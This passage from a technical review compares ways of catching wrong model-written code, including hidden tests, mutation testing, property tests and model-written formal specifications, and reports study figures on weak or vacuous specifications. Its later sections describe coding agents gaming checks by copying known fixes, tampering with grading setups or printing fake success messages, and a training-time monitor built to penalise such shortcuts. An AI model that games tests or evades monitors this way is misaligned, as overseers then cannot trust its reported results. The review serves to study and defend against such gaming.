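| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.9% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. The probable reason is the example in the prompt, which Vempaty and colleagues copied from the original system. The example contains a method without a postcondition and a main program full of `expect` statements, which compare results with expected values. Dafny assumes these statements are true during the proof and checks them only when the program runs. For most programs, it therefore proved little more than that the code was well formed and would finish.

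Of the 1,640 attempts on HumanEval, 1,519 still passed the original tests and 1,270 passed the larger EvalPlus suite. Dafny had accepted 1,625 (99.1%), so at least 355 of the accepted programs (22%) failed the larger suite. Some of those failures may be due to errors in the tests, but the share of programs verified was much higher than the share that were correct.

The last column of the table comes from a simple automatic check that at least one postcondition refers to a predicate or function from a separate specification file. The check takes less than a hundredth of a second per component.

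Vempaty and colleagues stress that a program can fail this check and still have a meaningful specification. For a function that doubles a number, `ensures r == 2 * x` fully specifies the result without naming any predicate. So the 1.9% may understate the share of useful specifications, though on HumanEval that share can't exceed 5.3%, because the other programs had no postcondition.

The check can also pass an empty specification. A predicate whose definition is simply `true` satisfies it.

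### Postconditions that are too weak

Vempaty and colleagues give a less extreme example. A method is meant to return the largest number in a list, and its postcondition refers to a predicate called `MaxCorrect`. But the predicate accepts any non-negative output, so a method that returns 0 for the list [5,3,7] satisfies it.

Their own system for writing verified code enforces the check on references, so every component it delivers has a postcondition that names something in the specification. For two benchmarks in Rust, they also required a proof for every component, with no unproved code in between. They then ran the fully verified programs on hidden tests:

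| Benchmark | Attempts | Fully verified | Failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP-Rust | 2,080 | 1,080 | 124 (11.48%) |
| VeriContest, LeetCode problems | 6,870 | 1,545 | 229 (14.82%) |

The last column is close to a wrong-pass share for proofs against specifications that a model wrote itself. A weak specification is the most likely cause of many of these failures, but Vempaty and colleagues point out that the fault could also lie in the translation from Dafny to Rust, the code that passes data to the program, a resource limit or the tests themselves. They did not sort the failures by cause.

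The other 1,316 verified programs on VeriContest passed their hidden tests. Vempaty and colleagues used Post2Exe, a method Xie and colleagues had developed for the benchmark, to check whether the specifications were also right. Post2Exe turns a postcondition into an ordinary function and runs it on right and wrong outputs. The full evaluation also checks that the precondition is equivalent to the benchmark's own, that the code passes its tests, and that the proof is valid.

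Only 535 of the 1,316 (40.7%) met all four conditions. The share with a correct postcondition may be higher, since a program could also have failed because of its precondition. Even so, the result suggests that far more specifications were faulty than the 14.82% of failed programs would indicate. A solver that is trying to do the task often writes a correct program even when its specification would have allowed a wrong one. Such a specification becomes dangerous when the solver makes a mistake or looks for the easiest program to prove.

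All of these results come from one model, and Vempaty and colleagues built the second system themselves. They warn against reading their 7.79% success rate on VeriContest (535 of 6,870 attempts) as better than GPT-5.5's 5.51%, because the two evaluations allowed different numbers of attempts and repairs.

The proofs of all 1,325 VeriContest theorems, described in the last section, also depend on the benchmark's specifications. Experts reviewed the specifications, and most problems include a set of correct cases and a set of altered cases for testing them. According to Serbanuta and colleagues, whose version has 1,007 problems, the 61 in the extended set have no such tests.

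### Testing the precondition and postcondition on examples

A specification can be wrong in four ways. Its precondition can exclude valid inputs or admit invalid ones, and its postcondition can reject correct outputs or accept wrong ones. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tests for all four.

The 581 tasks come from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. A model reads the problem and writes a precondition and a postcondition for Verus, the proof tool for Rust. The evaluation first uses Verus to try to prove that the specification accepts or rejects each test case as it should. If the result is inconclusive, the evaluation translates the specification into ordinary Rust code and runs it.

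Official contest tests supply valid inputs and correct outputs. Wrong outputs are harder to obtain, and many come from "hacks", inputs that contestants devise to break one another's solutions. A hack that the site rejects as invalid can be used to test the precondition. If the site accepts the hack and the attacked program answers wrongly, that answer can be used as a realistic wrong output. Someone with an ordinary acceptance check can likewise test it on their solver's past mistakes.

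| Model | Specifications that pass on valid inputs and right outputs | Specifications that pass all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |

About a quarter of the GPT-5.3-Codex specifications that passed on valid inputs and correct outputs also accepted an invalid input or a wrong output. A developer who tested them only on correct examples would have missed this. Newer models have since replaced all three and may do better.

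Asking a model to judge a specification is a weak substitute for running it. When GPT-5.3-Codex reviewed 191 of its own specifications that compiled but were wrong, it approved 49 (25.7%).

### Which examples reveal which mistakes

*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such examples work by applying mutation testing to specifications. It started from specifications that were provably equivalent to a trusted reference, then added, deleted, tightened or loosened a condition to produce 943 altered versions. The examples detected 81.8% of these overall, but the rate depended on the type of change.

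| Change | Example that should reveal it | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition excludes more inputs | valid input | 391 of 394 |
| Precondition admits more inputs | invalid input | 46 of 62 |
| Postcondition accepts more outputs | wrong output | 334 of 415 |
| Postcondition accepts fewer outputs | right output | 0 of 72 |

Some misses occurred because the invalid inputs broke more than one condition. In one task, a function takes a number N and an array of length N, and the altered precondition no longer required N to be positive. Every invalid input in the test set had an array of the wrong length, so the altered precondition still rejected it. As far as possible, each invalid input should break only one condition, and each wrong output should break only one guarantee.

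The last row is zero because of how the researchers built the experiment. They kept an altered specification only if the existing program still satisfied it, and the right outputs came from the reference program, which presumably behaves the same way. In practice, a postcondition that is too strict causes false rejections. Suppose a task asks for any shortest list in a collection, but the specification requires the first one. Outputs from a program that always returns the first would never reveal the mistake, but right outputs from several different programs might.

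Wang and colleagues also evaluated specifications that models had written. They used four existing systems and five models, including GPT-4o and others that are now old, on 762 small tasks. Verus accepted 7,081 usable results.

Only 104 of these (1.5%) had a precondition that no input can meet or a postcondition that is always true. Wang and colleagues found them by using Verus to try to prove that each specification had one of these flaws, which requires neither a reference nor examples. The contrast with the 94.7% of programs that had no postcondition suggests that when the system asks for a specification, models seldom write an empty one. Incomplete specifications are a harder problem.

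Examples exposed many more faults, rejecting 23.6% of the accepted results. In one case, a function had to return a shortest list from a collection. The specification required the result to have the right length but didn't require it to come from the collection, so it accepted [9] for the lists [1,2] and [3].

Wang and colleagues then tried to prove each specification equivalent to the reference. Only 42.3% of the accepted results passed this comparison as well as the examples and the test for emptiness. Some of the other 57.7% may still be correct, because Verus can fail to find a proof that exists. There was firm evidence of a fault in about 24% of the accepted results. Usually the specification got an example wrong, and sometimes it was proved to be empty. Of the specifications that passed all their examples, Verus could prove only 63.2% equivalent to the reference.

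### When the reference specification is wrong

These comparisons assume that the reference is right. Wang and colleagues flagged 61 of the 762 reference specifications as suspicious, for instance because models from several families had written a stricter one. Two judges and an expert then compared each flagged specification with its program and identified 36 as probably defective. Of these, 20 lacked a guarantee, 7 stated a condition wrongly, 6 were vacuous, and 3 left out a property that Verus contracts can't express.

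The 61 cases were the most suspicious of the 762, so the overall defect rate is unknown. The reviewers also did not compare the specifications with the original task descriptions.

One of the defective references was for a function that returns the smallest element of an array. The reference required the result to be no larger than any element but did not require it to be in the array, so for [5,3,7] it would also accept 0. Eleven accepted specifications from five models all included the missing requirement. After the researchers added it to the reference and updated the proof, Verus could prove 10 of the 11 equivalent to the corrected reference.

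A developer without a trusted reference can apply the same idea by asking several models to write the specification independently. If most of their specifications include a requirement that the current version lacks, the current version may be incomplete. Someone still has to check the requirement against the task, since the models' specifications may all include the same unnecessary assumption.

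### Bugs in verified distributed systems

Experts also leave gaps when they write specifications by hand. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research systems with machine-checked proofs. In each, several servers keep copies of the same data and must stay consistent even when messages get lost or a server crashes. The researchers read the code, ran tests and found 16 bugs:

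| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | no requirement to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | a build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Unproved code around the verified part, and its runtime | 11 | a server assumed that a whole request always arrives in one piece |

None of the bugs was a mistake in the distributed protocols, the most complicated part of these systems, although the researchers spent more than eight months looking for one. A year of bug reports for four unverified systems contained 12 such mistakes. Those systems are larger and have many more users, so the counts aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the proofs prevented bugs in the parts of the systems they covered.

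The bug in the specification of IronFleet, one of the three systems, shows how easily a specification can omit a requirement. A network sometimes delivers the same request twice, and a server that carries out both copies might add to a counter twice. IronFleet's code prevented this, but its specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the protection by changing seven lines, and the code still passed verification.

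IronFleet's developers confirmed the gap but didn't consider it a bug. They said they had not set out to prove that the system carries out each request exactly once, and that an application built on it could remove duplicates itself. They responded by adding a comment to the source code. Whether or not the gap counted as a bug, a program that relied on each request being carried out exactly once could still go wrong.

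The other specification bug was in a test program for a photo-sharing application. After finding that a post contained "Uploaded", the program should have checked that the photo existed. Instead, it checked that the post wasn't empty, which was already certain, so the check could never fail.

Fonseca and colleagues suggest two ways to find such gaps. The first is to disable parts of a correct program at random and run the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification may not require what the disabled code did. Their tool rediscovered the IronFleet gap this way, but it needed 8,015 attempts on average for one of the three functions they tried, partly because several changes had to match before the proof would pass.

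The second is to prove consequences of the specification and check whether they make sense. The researchers combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that a single operation could leave the counter in any state. A counter shouldn't behave that way, so the specification had to be missing something. For the interval task, a similar test would use Dafny to check whether the specification allows an empty result for a nonempty input.

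### Is a specification easier to check than a program?

One objection to formal specifications is that they only move the problem from checking the program to checking the specification. The usual reply, which Fonseca and colleagues also give, is that a specification is often smaller and simpler than the program, so a person can check it by reading.

The reply works best when a simple requirement needs a complicated program. The replicated servers in IronFleet must behave like a single server, which is much easier to state than to achieve. After one careful review, a specification can also be used to check any number of later programs.

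The specification for the interval task is longer than the eight-line Python solution, but a person can read and test each of its clauses separately, without following how a loop changes a list.

The reply fails when the specification repeats the computation. One of Agarwal and colleagues' tasks is to count the points with whole-number coordinates that lie inside at least one of several circles, all centred on the same line. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a postcondition that collects horizontal intervals, sorts them, merges them and adds up their lengths. The postcondition therefore contains its own interval-merging program, which is as hard to review as any other. It was also wrong, because it rejected the correct answer of 13 for a circle of radius 2 with a smaller circle inside it.

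Claude Opus 4.6 found a simpler description. At each whole-number position along the line, the points inside the circles form a single vertical strip, whose height is set by the circle that reaches highest there. The specification just adds up the points in these strips, and it passed every test.

Writing a correct specification can be harder than writing the program. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems with one correct output per input for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification. The same model solved 153 of them (81.8%) in ordinary Python, though its greater experience with Python may explain part of this result.

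Reading is also better at finding a wrong requirement than a missing one. A reader can compare each clause with the task description, but nothing in the specification shows that a clause is missing. Fonseca and colleagues admit that the gap in IronFleet's specification wasn't obvious to them at first. It also helps to take each sentence of the task description and find the clause that enforces it.

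Fonseca and colleagues have a second reply that doesn't depend on length. If the proof tool works, a wrong program passes only when the specification contains a matching mistake. Suppose a person writes the specification and a model writes the program, and each independently misreads one task in ten. Both then misread only one task in a hundred, and even then their mistakes may not match.

This protection disappears when one model writes both the specification and the code from the same reading of the task, just as it does when a solver writes its own tests. If the model misreads one task in ten, the specification and the code will contain the same mistake in one task in ten, instead of at most one in a hundred with independent readings.

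## Choosing and combining the checks by cost and effect

None of the four methods catches every wrong program, so anyone who depends on model-written code will probably need more than one. The choice depends on what they have to work with, the resources each method requires, and which wrong programs it misses.

| | Hidden tests | Mutation testing | Property-based tests | Specification and proof |
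|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | clear task description; reference solution to validate the tests | reference solution; existing tests | a rule for every valid input; a generator | complete formal specification |
| Cost to set up | hours per task in a large code base | little for the tool; minutes per surviving mutant | minutes for a small function; longer for a server or compiler | writing and checking the specification |
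| Cost to run | one run of the tests per program | one run of the tests per mutant | seconds to an hour per program | about a dollar per short program |
| Catches | memorised answers; untested combinations of features | gaps in the tests | memorised answers; faults on unusual inputs | any violation of the specification |
| Misses | behaviour that nobody wrote a test for | faults unlike the mutants; gaming | faults outside the properties or the generator's range | missing requirements; slow code; faults in unproved code |

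Mutation testing rejects wrong programs only indirectly, through the tests that someone writes to fill the gaps it finds.

### What the best results measure

Only some of the published results count wrong passes, while others count bugs found.

| Method | Best measured effect | Conditions | Study | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | known wrong programs fell from 4.3% to 1.1% of those accepted | 145 contest problems, three agents from 2025 | *EvilGenie* | wrong passes (lower bounds) |
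| Mutation testing | wrong patches fell from 70.5% to 58.3% of those accepted | a model trained with and without mutants, 270 repository tasks | Mohsin and colleagues | wrong passes, partly because the patches improved |
| Mutation testing | real bugs found rose from 26% to 54% | 50 Java bugs | Chang and colleagues | bugs found |
| Property-based tests | wrong programs fell from 28.2% to 16.4% of those that ran without an error | models from 2024 and 2025, inputs chosen by a model | He and colleagues | wrong passes |
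| Property-based tests | 65 new bugs confirmed | ten large programs | Naziri and colleagues | bugs found |
| Specification and proof | 11.5% and 14.8% of proved programs failed hidden tests | two Rust benchmarks, specifications written by a model | Vempaty and colleagues | wrong passes that remained, with no figure for the same programs without proofs |

The table can't be used to rank the methods because the experiments started with very different error rates. Before the checks were applied, 4.3% of the programs in the hidden-test experiment were wrong, compared with 70.5% of the patches in the mutation experiment. The tasks and solvers also had little in common.

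None of these studies ran all four methods on the same programs, as a fair comparison would require. Ma, Mikek and colleagues came closest in *SWE-Proof* (2026). They built a formal specification for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and used it to check patches by Claude Opus 4.8. About a quarter of the patches that had passed every hidden test violated the specification on some input.

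The specifications caught something that the tests had missed. But the agent that wrote them had seen the reference fix, and Ma and colleagues rejected any specification that disagreed with the repaired code. Some violations may therefore be choices that the issue leaves open rather than errors. The same problem made the wrong-pass share on DeepSWE uncertain.

Another study on a shared set of programs is less favourable to mutation testing. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) collected 6,066 hard-to-find faults in model-written Python programs. They had models write a pool of tests, then drew small suites from it, each chosen to match the whole pool on line coverage, branch coverage or mutation score.

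The suites chosen by mutation score contained an input that exposed the fault in 32.2% of cases, compared with 32.9% for line coverage and 38.9% for branch coverage. Whichever measure the researchers used, the tests failed on only 1% to 2% of the faults, because the expected results in the tests were usually wrong.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the gains Chang and colleagues measured when their model wrote tests for a correct program and received details of the surviving mutants. Hamidi and colleagues' models wrote tests for faulty programs, and the mutation score only helped to choose among existing tests.

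*SWEPatchTest (2026)* has a design that would suit a direct comparison of these checks. Each task comes with several correct patches and several incorrect ones, and a test suite scores well if it accepts the correct patches and rejects the incorrect ones. Researchers could also check the same patches with property tests or a proof.

### A combined example

Suppose a solver writes 1,000 programs, and 600 correct and 100 wrong ones pass the visible tests. Hidden tests then reject 60 of the wrong programs and 12 of the correct ones. What a set of property tests adds after that depends on which programs it catches. (The numbers are invented.)

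| Checks passed | Correct | Wrong | Wrong-pass share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible tests | 600 | 100 | 14.3% |
| Visible and hidden tests | 588 | 40 | 6.4% |
| The same, plus property tests that catch half of the remaining wrong programs | 588 | 20 | 3.3% |
| The same, plus property tests that mostly repeat the hidden tests | 588 | 36 | 5.8% |

The two sets of property tests could be equally good on their own, each catching 50 of the original 100 wrong programs. In the better case, the hidden tests had already caught 30 of those 50, so 20 are new. In the worse case, they had already caught 46, so only 4 are new.

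A developer choosing a second check should therefore try it on wrong programs that passed the first. A check that catches only 20 of the original 100 wrong programs would also bring the share down to 3.3% if all 20 are among the 40 that the hidden tests missed.

In the interval task, the held-back tests miss the same wrong programs as the visible tests with 7 added to every endpoint, so using both gains almost nothing. Property tests with small endpoints would also catch the program that uses a strict comparison.

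Methods that work very differently can still miss the same error. If the property test and the formal specification both cover only integer points, a program that merges [1,2] and [3,4] passes both, and the proof shows only that the program meets the wrong requirement.

Every added check can also reject correct programs. The hidden tests in the example reject 2% of them. Three such checks with independent errors would together reject about 6%.

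### How much real checks overlap

Sion and April measured the overlap between two groups of tests on small services containing 46 deliberate faults. One group came from the specification alone. The other came from a model that had also read the code and seen which mutants survived. Over five runs there were 230 chances to catch a fault:

| | Code-based tests caught it | Code-based tests missed it |
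|---|---|---|
| Specification-based tests caught it | 186 | 27 |
| Specification-based tests missed it | 7 | 10 |

The specification-based tests missed 7.4% of the 230 faults and the code-based tests missed 16.1%. Ten faults got past both groups, compared with about 3 if the misses had been unrelated. The model that wrote the code-based tests had seen the specification-based tests and could concentrate on their gaps. Without that advantage, the overlap might have been even larger.

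People sometimes use overlap to estimate how many faults remain, as ecologists estimate a fish population from two catches. The method multiplies the number of faults each group caught and divides by the number both caught, which here gives 213 × 193 / 186, or about 221 faults in total. The two groups caught 220 between them, so the estimate suggests that one fault remains, when ten do. The method assumes that the checks are independent, so its estimate is too low when they tend to miss the same faults.

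*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives counts for real patches from the study behind PatchDiff, the tool that compares a patch's behaviour with the reference. Of 877 patches that had passed a benchmark's selected tests, 68 failed when the researchers ran all the developers' tests. PatchDiff flagged 260, of which 215 had passed all the developers' tests.

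PatchDiff missed 23 of the 68 patches that the developers' tests rejected, and those tests accepted most of the patches that PatchDiff flagged. The two checks measure different things, but a PatchDiff flag doesn't prove that a patch is wrong. When people reviewed 77 of the flagged patches, they judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide on the other 51.

### When one model writes both the code and the checks

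When a model writes the tests after the code, the tests may repeat a misreading of the task that is already in the code. The model may also take whatever the code does as the intended behaviour.

*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing (2026)* measured how often such tests protect or expose faults, using three software projects with deliberately added faults. Depending on the project, 8.4% to 16.9% of the results came from tests that passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, so they would have flagged a fix as a regression. Only 2.4% to 4.8% came from tests that exposed the fault by failing on the faulty code and passing on the correct code. In one example, the fault reversed a check for a missing component, and the model's test required an ordinary call to raise an error, which happened only in the faulty version.

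This may be why Hamidi and colleagues' tests so rarely failed on faulty programs. When the researchers hid the code from a model and had it work out the expected results from the task description, fault detection improved by about 6.6% on average, and from 1% to 28.6% in the best case. Only the suites chosen by mutation score improved, although better expected results should help any suite.

A fresh session of the same model can write tests that catch more faults than those from the session that wrote the code. In Sion and April's experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 built the services and wrote its own tests, which caught 85.1% of the deliberate faults. A second session of the same model, which began without the builder's conversation or tests, wrote tests that caught 95.4%. Sion and April had registered this comparison and one other in advance. The second session's tests did better on 11 of the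 46 faults, the builder's tests did better on one, and there was no difference on the other 34.

The faults that made the difference were in behaviour the builder had programmed correctly but hadn't tested. For example, the payment service uses a key to recognise a repeated request, so that nobody pays twice. The key has to belong to the user, not to one login session. The builder got this right, but its tests wouldn't have failed if a later change had broken it.

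GPT-5.5, from another company, caught 85.1%, the same share as the builder's own tests. With only one pair of models, the experiment can't separate the effect of changing companies from a difference in ability, but it suggests that changing companies isn't enough by itself. Sion and April also cite an older experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which programs that people wrote independently still tended to fail on the same inputs.

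When Sion and April required programs to pass every independent test from the fresh session, they blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 cases. Many of these rejections came from a fault in their setup, which called some test functions without the necessary arguments. With that fault corrected, the tests still blocked 8 of the 15, or 2 when only tests that the reference passes were counted.

The builder had pointed out the faulty setup when it was asked to fix the supposed errors. A solver should therefore be able to dispute a failed check, and a person should decide who is right. To dispute a check, the solver needs to see the failing input but not the test code.

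All of the builder's programs were correct, so the experiment can't say how much a fresh session would lower the wrong-pass share.

### Which checks to use

For a small function with no side effects, such as the interval merge, property tests are usually the best start. The description determines the correct output, a slow reference implementation takes a few lines, and thousands of cases run in seconds. A few hand-picked examples should stay in the suite, and one round of mutation testing on the reference can reveal gaps in the tests and properties. A proof is worth adding if the function will run millions of times or if somebody could exploit a rare failure.

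For a patch to an existing repository, the easiest useful step is to run all of the project's tests instead of only those for the change. In the PatchDiff study, this rejected 7.8% of the patches that had passed the narrower selection. Hidden tests based on the issue are the next step, and they should be run on a trusted fix if there is one. Mutation testing can be limited to the changed lines.

A formal specification for such a patch helps only if it is correct. When Ma and colleagues gave the agent a correct one, it solved 95.1% of tasks, up from 85.0%, but it did no better than without one when it had to write its own. Ma and colleagues derived the correct specifications from the known fixes, which nobody has for a new issue.

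They report that only 56% of the agent's own specifications passed an audit, but also that 51% failed on solved tasks and 92% on unsolved ones. If the agent solved about 85% of tasks, those failure rates would mean that only about 43% passed. The figures may refer to different sets of specifications, but either way a large share was unreliable.

Work on a security-critical component should start with a list of things that must never happen, which a person approves before any code is written. Sion and April give the example of a service in which users may read only their own documents. No request by one user may return another user's document, whether by direct access, search or export. The service must also reject expired logins and never return a deleted document.

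They suggest testing this with random sequences of requests and random document numbers, and requiring the tests to kill every mutant of the code that checks permissions. If that code is small enough, it should also have a proof. The surrounding code still needs ordinary tests, since most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in verified systems were in code of that kind.

Ma and colleagues' procedure for checking specifications is a useful model. The reference must have a valid proof, and both the version before the fix and nearly all mutants of the reference must fail. Other models then write correct and faulty programs, each labelled with its expected verdict, and the proof tool runs on all of them.

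### Order of running and when to stop

The checks need testing first. *Before the Model Learns the Bug (2026)* describes a faulty code check that accepted 55.7% of a set of deliberately wrong programs, including some that printed a fake success message. A stricter version accepted none of them, but the programs were artificial, and real solvers may produce other kinds of wrong programs. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines (2026)* reports 28 defects in a single hidden test suite, of which 24 made the suite reject correct work and 2 made it accept incorrect work.

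A simple routine catches the worst of these defects. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes one for command-line tasks. The reference solution must pass in all five runs, and a script that does nothing must fail in all five. Reflection then has an agent try to pass each task without solving it, and discards every task where the agent succeeds.

If a program has to pass every check, the order of the checks affects only how long checking takes. It is best to start with the check that takes the least time per program it rejects. Suppose one check takes 5 seconds and rejects 10% of programs, and another takes 300 seconds and rejects 40%. If they reject programs independently, running the shorter check first takes an average of 275 seconds per program, and running it second takes 303.

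The one exception applies when the solver gets another attempt after a rejection. The hidden tests reserved for the final decision should then come last, whatever they cost, because each use reveals something about them. Expensive reviews also belong near the end. For software engineering tasks, for example, Reflection has a model look for gaming only in submissions that have already passed the tests.

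Another check is worth adding only if the wrong programs it removes would do more harm than the correct ones it removes would do good. Stroebl and colleagues score a correct program as 1 and subtract a penalty for a wrong one. The hidden tests in the combined example remove 60 wrong programs and 12 correct ones, so they are worth using if the penalty is above 0.2. A later check that removes 4 wrong programs and 12 correct ones is worth adding only if the penalty is above 3, before counting the cost of building it.

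It also makes sense to stop adding tests when an attacker finds only differences that the task leaves open, because a clearer description will then help more than another test. But a failed attack doesn't measure the wrong-pass share, since ordinary solvers make mistakes that an attacker may never try.

### Estimating the remaining wrong-pass share

The most direct way to estimate the share of accepted programs that are wrong is to have someone compare a random sample of them with their task descriptions. If 3 of 100 are wrong, the estimate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6% to 8.5%. Both outcomes of the combined example, 3.3% and 5.8%, fall within that interval, and telling them apart reliably would take several hundred reviews.

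If the reviewers find nothing wrong in n programs, we can be 95% confident that the true share of faulty programs is below roughly 3/n, the same bound that applies when a suite kills every mutant. Showing that the share is below 5% therefore takes a clean sample of 60 programs, and showing that it is below 1% takes about 300.

This makes high standards hard to meet. If a wrong program does 100 times as much harm as a correct one does good, accepting programs does more good than harm only when fewer than about 1% of them are wrong. The lowest wrong-pass figure in the table is 1.1%, which is a lower bound.

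To estimate how many accepted programs are wrong, reviewers can sample suspicious programs at a higher rate than the rest, but reviewing only the suspicious ones biases the estimate. Suppose the checks accept 608 programs, and a model flags 58 of them as suspicious. Reviewers examine 30 of the flagged programs at random and find 12 wrong (40%). They also examine 70 of the other 550 at random and find 1 wrong (1.4%). Multiplying each rate by the size of its group gives an estimate of about 23 + 8 = 31 wrong programs, or 5.1% of the total.

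Reviewers also need a way to mark programs as undecided. Wu and colleagues recommend keeping such cases in the results. If 3 programs in a sample of 100 are wrong and 5 are undecided, the report should give an error rate of 3% to 8%, before allowing for sampling error.

### How the solver obtained its pass

All four methods judge the finished program. If an agent finds the project's original fix online and copies it, the program may be correct and should pass any test of its behaviour. The copying may not matter to someone who only needs working code, but it matters for benchmark scores, for training, and whenever the agent wasn't permitted to look up the fix.

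In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team used a monitor to detect shortcuts, such as searching for the original fix or opening a page that contains it. The monitor checks the record of each run, including commands, network access and edited files, against a list of patterns. During training, a match reduces the model's reward. The team regularly has another model review recent runs and adds any new shortcuts to the list.

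The team had already blocked some easier shortcuts, for instance by removing later commits from the repositories' history. In an analysis of the training runs, agents that tampered with the grading setup passed 41.5% of the time, compared with 60.0% overall. Agents that retrieved the solution still passed more often than the overall rate, at 72.3%.

Without monitoring during training, an average of 28.57% of runs across three versions of SWE-bench passed the tests but triggered the monitor, and 40.22% passed without triggering it. With monitoring during training, these figures were 0.56% and 60.53%. The flagged share of passing runs therefore fell from 41.5% to 0.9%.

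None of the four methods produced this improvement. According to the paper's introduction, it came from the monitor and a model that removes tasks with unclear instructions or unsuitable tests, but the reported comparison is between training with and without the monitor.

These percentages don't measure wrong-pass shares, because a copied fix can be correct and an unflagged program can be wrong. The team also used the same monitor to penalise shortcuts in training and to count them afterwards. If the model had learned a shortcut that the monitor doesn't recognise, runs that used it would have counted as clean.

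### Does every fixed check eventually fail?

The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as the solver improves. Its training curves give this some support, since without the monitor the pass rate could stay high late in training while the share of clean passes fell sharply. But the team kept updating its monitor and reports no comparison with an unchanged one, so the experiment doesn't show that the updates were necessary.

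The team also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide every interesting question about what programs do. No check can therefore give the right verdict on every program, but a proof checker can avoid ever accepting an incorrect program if it also rejects some correct ones. For the interval task, whose specification allows only one answer per input, a stronger solver can cheat only by finding a fault in the proof tool.

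Results are mixed on whether stronger models are more likely than weaker ones to pass incomplete checks with wrong solutions. In Rajan's study, the stronger attacker hacked more than twice as many tasks as the weaker one. But on Helff and colleagues' logic puzzles, nearly all of GPT-5 nano's passing answers were wrong, while almost none of GPT-5's were.

A stronger solver may find more ways past a check, but it also writes more correct programs. Suppose every correct program passes, the share of correct programs rises from 60% to 90%, and the chance that a wrong one passes doubles from 25% to 50%. The share of accepted programs that are wrong then falls from 14.3% to 5.3%, even though the check catches a smaller fraction of wrong programs. If the solver improves only at getting past the check, and 60% of its programs are still correct, that share rises to 25%. A sample of programs accepted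 from the old solver can't be used to predict which of these will happen, so a new sample is needed when the solver changes.
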